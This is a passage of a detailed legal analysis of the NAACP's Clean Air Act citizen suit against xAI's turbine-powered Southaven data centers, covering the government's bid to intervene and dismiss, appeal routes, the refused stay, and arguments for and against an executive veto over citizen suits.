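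A separate rule, Rule 4(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, sometimes saves a premature appeal. It allows a party to file a notice of appeal after the judge announces a decision but before the formal order. The Supreme Court has limited this to decisions that would have been appealable if the order had followed immediately. The government could argue that the rule applies because Brown announced her decision by telephone. Filing a new notice against the October 19 order would be safer, and the government has until December 18, 2026 to do so because the rules allow 60 days when the United States is a party.

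### Whether the October 19 order is appealable

A new notice would still have to fit one of the exceptions, and Brown's decision to let the government in removed the easiest one. *Stringfellow v. Concerned Neighbors in Action* (1987) is a close parallel. Residents near a toxic-waste site in California wanted to join the government's lawsuit over it. The judge admitted them with restrictions, including a ban on adding their own claims, and they appealed the restrictions. The Supreme Court held that they had to wait because, as parties, they could raise the issue after the final judgment. The NAACP can argue that the government must wait too, since it is now a party, though without all the powers it wanted.

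The government's best argument for an immediate appeal is the collateral-order doctrine, which allows one if waiting would destroy the right at stake. The government claims a right to stop the NAACP's suit from going forward, and an appeal after trial could reverse the result but could not undo the years of litigation. However, the Supreme Court has warned that a party can describe almost any reason for dismissal as a right to avoid trial.

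Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the government can appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a fraud suit that a private party brought on its behalf under the False Claims Act. That law expressly gives the government the power to dismiss such suits. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit heard an immediate appeal of this kind, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hear a similar one. Neither decision binds the Fifth Circuit.

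These are the main routes to an appeal before final judgment:

| Route | When it is available | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of intervention | A judge keeps out someone with a right to join | Brown let the government join |
| Collateral-order doctrine | A ruling conclusively settles an important issue separate from the merits, and a later appeal would come too late | Appeals courts disagree about similar orders |
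| 28 U.S.C. § 1292(a)(1) | A judge grants or refuses an injunction | Brown had not ruled on the injunction by late October |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b) | A judge certifies a debatable legal question whose answer could bring the case to an end sooner | Brown and the Fifth Circuit would both have to agree |
| Rule 54(b) | A judge enters final judgment on one claim among several | Brown would have to decide the crossclaim and find no good reason to delay an appeal |
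| Mandamus | A judge clearly oversteps, and no other remedy is adequate | The right to dismissal would have to be "clear and indisputable" |

xAI could also seek certification under § 1292(b). Without it, the company cannot appeal the October 30 order until the case ends. The order seems a plausible candidate for certification, because a ruling that citizen suits are unconstitutional would end the case, and judges have publicly disagreed about the issue. Brown would still have to think an early appeal worthwhile.

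### The refused pause

An appeal does not by itself stop the rest of a lawsuit, so the government also asked the Fifth Circuit to stay, or pause, the proceedings before Brown. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a court considering a stay looks at four things:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal
- whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
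- whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties
- where the public interest lies

The first two matter most, and the applicant has no right to a stay even if it might suffer irreparable harm.

xAI supported the request on 12 October. It is a defendant in Brown's court, but the appeal was the government's, so xAI filed its brief as an amicus. Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". xAI also predicted "billions of dollars in financial losses" if Brown stopped the turbines, and said hundreds of millions of people who use Grok and other companies' models would feel the effects.

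Those other models include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which xAI said the Southaven facilities also "support". This makes a shutdown look more damaging, but it weakens the suggestion that the military would be the one to suffer. Because xAI provides computing power to its competitors, it has a lot of civilian work it could cut first, although its contracts might make that expensive.

The pollution weighed in the NAACP's favor. xAI replied that the area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It cited air monitors and modeling by experts as evidence that the turbines had not pushed pollution above those limits and would not do so later. The NAACP disputes this, but it doesn't need to prove a violation of those standards to show that a plant needed a permit.

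The bigger problem with xAI's brief is that nearly all the harm it described would come from an injunction, and Brown had not issued one. A stay would only have spared the government and xAI a hearing, and courts do not usually treat the cost of litigation as irreparable harm. If Brown ordered a shutdown, xAI could appeal immediately and ask for a stay of that order. The government's more immediate complaint was that it might miss the hearing, but Brown resolved that by letting it join the case.

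The Dispute Index reported on 22 October that the Fifth Circuit had refused the stay. The refusal did not end the appeal, and it is weak evidence of how the court would rule on the government's power to dismiss, because a stay request can fail on any of the four factors or because the appeal seems premature.

### The crossclaim of 23 October

The government's 23 October pleading asks Brown to declare that the right to intervene in a citizen suit includes a right to dismiss it, and that the NAACP's suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The crossclaim technically means the administration is suing the NAACP, as some headlines said, but it does not ask for damages. Moltzen reports that, apart from the declaration, the government seeks only its costs, which in federal court usually means items such as filing fees and transcripts, not lawyers' fees.

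The crossclaim repeats the argument Brown had rejected four days earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice contends that the "power to execute federal law belongs to the Executive Branch" and that letting the NAACP continue would "impermissibly encroach" on that power. The department asked Brown in June to dismiss the case on this theory, and in October to declare the theory correct. She cannot make that declaration without reversing herself, and her ruling a week later that citizen suits do not violate Article II makes a reversal even less likely.

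In its crossclaim, the government also seeks more power than Congress was willing to give the EPA Administrator in 1990. That year Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the Administrator join a citizen suit, take over the claims for civil penalties and end the citizen's own penalty claims. Brown thought this showed at most that some members believed existing law gave the Administrator no such power. That caution is sensible, because a legislature can reject a proposal for many reasons, including a belief that it is unnecessary. Still, the amendment covered only penalties, whereas the government now also claims the power to end the request for an injunction.

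Besides needing a pleading to stay in the case, the government had a practical reason to file a crossclaim that it would probably lose before Brown. The crossclaim may improve its chances of an early appeal. If Brown rejects it, the government can ask her to enter a final judgment on it under Rule 54(b), and then appeal that judgment while the NAACP's claims against xAI continue. The government could not use Rule 54(b) to appeal her denial of the June motion, because a motion is not a claim.

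The crossclaim also has a timing advantage, because it concerns what the Clean Air Act and the Constitution allow and does not expire when xAI answers. The June motion relied on the rule that lets a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant answers, and xAI's answer would normally have been due on 13 November, two weeks after Brown denied the company's motion to dismiss.

The government does not argue that the turbines are legal. Bot Mutiny describes a footnote in which the government says that it did not intervene as a defendant and so does not have to state defenses to the NAACP's claims. The government mentions that MDEQ found no permits necessary and that Mississippi "has declined any enforcement", but it does so to show that the authorities made a choice, not to defend MDEQ's reading of the rules.

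This was probably deliberate, since a defense of the turbines would have had to address EPA's January statement about turbines on trailers. The NAACP had suggested that the government could join as a defendant or file as an amicus, but xAI objected in its October brief that the Act does not provide for that. As a defendant, the government would have had to argue the facts and the permit rules. It may have to do some of this anyway if it opposes the preliminary injunction, since Brown will consider whether the NAACP is likely to win.

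The NAACP had 21 days to answer the crossclaim or ask Brown to dismiss it, which would also put its deadline on 13 November unless she extended it. There are hardly any facts to dispute, so she could decide the claim from written arguments, without a trial.

### The injunction request and the turbines

Brown told the parties in the summer that she did not want to delay the October hearing on the NAACP's request for an injunction, according to the government's September motion. But on October 24 Moltzen still described the injunction only as something the NAACP had requested, and the reports of the October 30 order do not mention a hearing or a decision on it.

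The turbines have kept running in the meantime, although there are fewer of them. *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026) reported at the end of August that the company had powered down eleven, the number its agreement with the state required it to stop by 28 August. Gaffney found dozens still running in September. In its brief of 12 October, xAI said that "nearly a dozen" had gone. So in the six weeks after that first deadline, the company seems to have removed no more turbines than the agreement required, despite its promise to remove them rapidly. That would leave 58 turbines.

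The delay has already reduced what an injunction could achieve. An order on 24 August could have stopped all 69 turbines, but one in January 2027 would affect at most 42 if the company meets its next deadline. Those 42 all arrived without catalytic controls and would be among the dirtiest, unless xAI has added the controls it promised.

If every temporary turbine leaves by July 2027, xAI can argue that the request for an order against them is moot. A defendant that stops voluntarily has to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to resume. The enforceable deadlines in xAI's agreement with the state would help it show this, but its expansion plans would not. In late October, Musk announced two more data centers for the Southaven site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Webull reports that the Southaven plant is to supply additional facilities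 as well as Colossus 2. If the permanent plant cannot meet that demand in time, the company would have the same reason to bring in trailer-mounted turbines that it had in 2025. The claims for penalties over past conduct would survive whether or not the request for an order is moot.

### The position on 22 November 2026

As of November 22, the latest entry on Earthjustice's case page was the October 30 order. The page lists no injunction, which the NAACP's lawyers would almost certainly have announced, and no settlement or new appeal. It includes only selected updates, so it may omit routine developments such as xAI's answer, the NAACP's response to the crossclaim or a new hearing date.

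If the NAACP and xAI agreed on a settlement that needed Brown's approval, the government could argue against the terms in court as a party. The Act's 45-day federal review would not apply, because it covers only citizen suits in which the United States is not a party.

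## What the government's theory would change for other citizen suits

A Fifth Circuit ruling for the government would bind federal judges only in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. But Texas and Louisiana have many of the country's refineries and chemical plants, and the government could cite the ruling in any other court. Nearly every major environmental statute has a citizen-suit section, as *Taking Water* (Bonnell, 2025) notes. In a footnote to its June memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice listed four besides the Clean Air Act's and called them "similar", so that precedents about one are "persuasive" for another. The department needed this point to apply *Gwaltney*, a Clean Water Act case, to the Clean Air Act, but it would also help the department extend a Clean Air Act victory to the other laws.

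### How the other laws are worded

Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that defends companies in citizen suits, cautions that these laws differ in text and structure, though it thinks the "basic logic" of the government's position could still apply. The table compares the Clean Air Act with the four laws the department listed and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

| Law | Who may intervene as of right | Can citizens seek civil penalties? |
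|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | The EPA Administrator, "at any time in the proceeding" | Yes |
| Clean Water Act | The EPA Administrator | Yes |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (hazardous waste) | The EPA Administrator | Yes |
| Superfund law (contaminated sites) | The United States, the state, or both | Yes |
| Endangered Species Act | The Attorney General, if the responsible cabinet secretary asks | No |
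| Safe Drinking Water Act | The EPA Administrator or the Attorney General | No |

The Superfund law is a problem for the government's theory because it gives states a right to intervene too. If that right includes a right to dismiss, a state could end a citizen's Superfund suit even when EPA supports it. The government could avoid this result by arguing that the power to dismiss comes from the President's constitutional role, which states do not share. But then its argument would rely little on the intervention clause.

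Under the last two laws in the table, citizens can win court orders but not penalties. The department based its constitutional argument on penalties payable to the Treasury, so a court could accept that argument without affecting these suits. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* describes one such suit, which residents of Flint, Michigan, used to help secure safe drinking water.

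The Clean Water Act gives the government more ways to block citizen suits than the Clean Air Act does. Under the water law, EPA and many states can stop citizens' penalty claims by pursuing an administrative penalty, without going to court. The hazardous-waste law blocks some suits once EPA has ordered a cleanup. A judge might conclude that Congress, having written these specific limits, did not also intend to give the government an unwritten veto.

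None of the six laws would give the government a new power over suits against federal agencies, because each lets it intervene only if it is not already a party. Some of the victories that critics fear losing were won against federal agencies. For example, Morath's *Trump administration moves to block public from enforcing environmental protection laws* mentions a case that halted a dam to protect an endangered species, and Environmental Protection Network's *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (2026) mentions litigation that forced EPA to act on toxic water pollutants.

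### How often citizens sue and what the government has done

Morath, a law professor at Wake Forest University, counts more than 2,000 citizen suits since the 1970s. Her figure appears to come from a paper published around 2009, so the total is probably higher now. Even twice that number would average fewer than 100 a year. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, says in an interview in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* (Wittenberg, 2026) that the Clean Air Act alone regulates tens of thousands of industrial facilities. Most of those facilities will never face a citizen suit, though the possibility of one may still encourage them to comply.

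Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the federal government has intervened in these suits or objected to them. Before June 2026, it had apparently never intervened in the way it did in the xAI case, as the Harvard program noted.

Earlier administrations could respond to a citizen suit they disliked by bringing their own case and settling it, as in *City of Dallas*, by objecting to a proposed settlement between the citizens and the company, or by arguing the law as a friend of the court. In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund*, environmental groups sued the county over wastewater that reached the ocean through groundwater. The first Trump administration sided with the county in the Supreme Court and argued that the Clean Water Act did not cover such pollution. The Court rejected that reading in 2020, and the groups later won in the trial court. Under the government's current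 theory, the administration might have ended the suit without asking any court to interpret the Act.

Tom Mariani, who used to run the Justice Department's environmental enforcement section, told Wittenberg that the department now wants to "intervene for the purpose of not prosecuting". The federal government or a state normally intervenes to take over enforcement.

The department does not appear to have intervened this way in a second case since June. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A pillar of environmental enforcement is targeted by Trump* (2026), an Associated Press article from August, mentions four pending challenges to citizen suits but describes federal intervention only in the xAI case. The department may be waiting for the Fifth Circuit to rule, since a loss there would make the argument harder to use elsewhere.

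### What each result on appeal would do

Greenberg Traurig, another firm that advises companies, thinks a narrow ruling on the statute is more likely than a sweeping constitutional one. The Fifth Circuit could also decide that the government appealed too early, which would leave the larger question open.

| Result | Effect on Clean Air Act suits | Effect on other laws |
|---|---|---|
| The court dismisses the appeal as premature | Brown's ruling stands but binds no other judge | Little |
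| The court agrees with Brown that the Act contains no veto | The government cannot end citizen suits by objecting in Mississippi, Louisiana or Texas | A strong precedent against a veto under similar wording |
| The court finds a right to dismiss in the Act | EPA can end suits it opposes in those three states | The government would have to win the same reading law by law |
| A court holds that the Constitution forbids private suits for public penalties | Penalty claims end, or survive only if the government does not object | The same rule would probably reach every law that sends penalties to the Treasury |

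Congress could reverse a ruling about the statute by amending the Act. It could not overturn a constitutional ruling that way, but it could probably restore the kind of citizen suit it created in 1970, which did not allow penalties.

If the government won on statutory grounds, the effect would depend on when its right to dismiss expires. If that right ended once the company answered the complaint, the government would have to act early. Companies could give it more time by filing a motion to dismiss before answering, as xAI did, and ask for federal help in the meantime.

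If the right lasted until judgment, any administration in office while a citizen suit was pending could end it. Beveridge & Diamond's *The Citizens Are Coming*, an article from February 2025, notes that the Fifth Circuit affirmed the penalty in the ExxonMobil case fourteen years after the plaintiffs sued. Obama, Trump and Biden each held office during that time, and with that right any of them could have ended the case. A company facing a large penalty would have good reason to prolong the litigation until a friendlier President took office.

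A veto would also affect states and cities, because they count as "persons" who can bring citizen suits. A state could sue over smoke from a plant across its border only as long as the federal government did not object.

Greenberg Traurig says even a limited win might encourage the government to intervene again where EPA has not required a permit or has accepted a company's view of the rules. Many disputes over new technology fit that description, in which a company often asks a regulator how an old rule applies to unfamiliar equipment.

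Only the Supreme Court could issue a constitutional ruling that applies nationwide. On 30 June 2025 it declined to hear a case in which ExxonMobil asked it to limit citizen suits by overruling *Laidlaw*, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that had urged it to take the case. That refusal is weak evidence of how the justices would rule on the President's powers, because ExxonMobil's petition concerned standing. Richard Lazarus, an environmental-law professor at Harvard, told the Associated Press that the Court is now "more like Scalia's court" than when Scalia was on it.

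### The case for federal control

The main argument for a veto is that somebody accountable to voters should decide when to punish a company, because enforcement involves choices about which violations matter and what else a penalty or shutdown would affect. Voters can reject a President who makes those choices badly, but they have no say over who leads an environmental group. A Justice Department spokesperson told KTVZ that the Act should not "let private interest groups trump the Executive Branch's exercise of enforcement discretion".

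Private enforcers can also have different incentives from public officials. *The Citizens Are Coming* says a group that sues can get legal fees, publicity, donations and money for environmental projects, which may go to local organizations. It also says even a weak case can burden a company for years. Congress set high maximum penalties knowing that officials usually ask for much less, and a private group may have less reason to hold back. A judge can reduce the penalty at the end, but that doesn't make up for years of litigation.

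The costs are most troubling when the defendant is small. Luttrell, the Tennessee town that Pacific Legal Foundation (2025) defended against a Clean Water Act suit, has about 1,000 residents. The foundation does not charge its clients, but another town of that size might have to pay for its own defense. In the foundation's announcement of the Springfield case, its lawyer Sean Radomski calls citizen suits a "bludgeon" that private groups can use "without checks or limits".

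Federal control over citizen suits could also make regulators' advice more reliable. If a private group can sue a company that followed the responsible agency's written advice, the company can rely less on that advice and may invest elsewhere. A veto would let the government protect such a company while allowing other citizen suits to proceed. The government would have to object openly in court, so voters would know it was responsible.

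### The case against a veto

The Environmental Protection Network, whose members include more than 750 former EPA staff, thinks a government veto over citizen suits would defeat their purpose. David Uhlmann, who led EPA's enforcement office, said it would turn the right to sue into "a permission slip the Executive Branch can revoke". He warned that any administration could use it to protect favored industries. A Republican President could protect data centers and refineries, and a Democratic one could protect battery factories.

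The loss would matter more when EPA is enforcing less. The Associated Press reports that a federal memo allows enforcement that could slow energy projects only in extreme cases, such as an "imminent and substantial threat to human health". Beveridge & Diamond predicted in February 2025 that environmental groups would file more suits as EPA enforcement declined. With a veto, the administration could cut back its own enforcement and stop private groups from suing in its place.

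Laura Thoms of Earthjustice told the Associated Press that a President could use a veto over citizen suits to waive laws for friends. She expects people in states with strong protections to manage without these suits, while others would live in "sacrifice zones". Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the concern about favors does not depend on proof that xAI received one. The Justice Department says courts cannot review its reasons for dismissing a suit, which would make a corrupt reason hard to detect.

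Critics disagree about how far the theory would spread. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told Wittenberg that an Article II argument "sweeps across everything". The Environmental Protection Network says the theory could put pressure on private suits over fair housing, disability access and consumer protection. *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* (King, 2026) reported an expectation that it would reach civil-rights and antitrust laws. The June memorandum disclaims any general objection to civil-rights and antitrust suits, so these are predictions about later cases. The predictions are more plausible for suits that seek only an injunction than for suits that compensate the plaintiff.

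Morath sees the June motion as part of a wider effort to concentrate power in the executive branch. Reinoehl makes a similar argument about public participation in the Public Citizen article *Trump's DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens' Involvement*. The article connects the motion to an April 2025 directive telling agencies to repeal some rules without public comment, and to the government's decision to disable a tool that people used to submit comments. Those policies may have a common motive, but they don't affect whether the Clean Air Act contains a veto.

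The accountability argument is stronger for Luttrell than for xAI, which can afford good lawyers and a long case. The argument is also weaker when the government claims it doesn't have to justify its decision to a court. Congress could address both problems by requiring a hearing and stated reasons before any dismissal, but the Justice Department is asking for the power to dismiss without those conditions.

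### What a state's approval protects

Under Brown's rulings, a letter like MDEQ's gives a data-center builder little protection except from the state that wrote it. EPA and the neighbors can still enforce the federal rules, and the letter would not stop a judge from shutting the plant down.

A permit protects a builder much better than a letter like MDEQ's. Under 42 U.S.C. § 7661c(f), an operating permit for a large source can include the agency's finding that a particular requirement does not apply, and a company that complies with the permit can rely on that finding. The public can comment on a draft of the permit and EPA can object to it, but MDEQ's letter went through neither step.

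Judges in other states may read their states' plans differently, particularly if a plan defines "mobile source". Greenberg Traurig also distinguishes agencies' litigation positions from the permit rules that determine a company's status. A builder that relied on the government's support for xAI would be relying on a litigation position.

A government win would give builders some protection from citizen suits, but only while the administration supported the builders. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2462, the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. If xAI violated the Act in August 2025, EPA could seek penalties until August 2030, more than a year and a half after the next President takes office.
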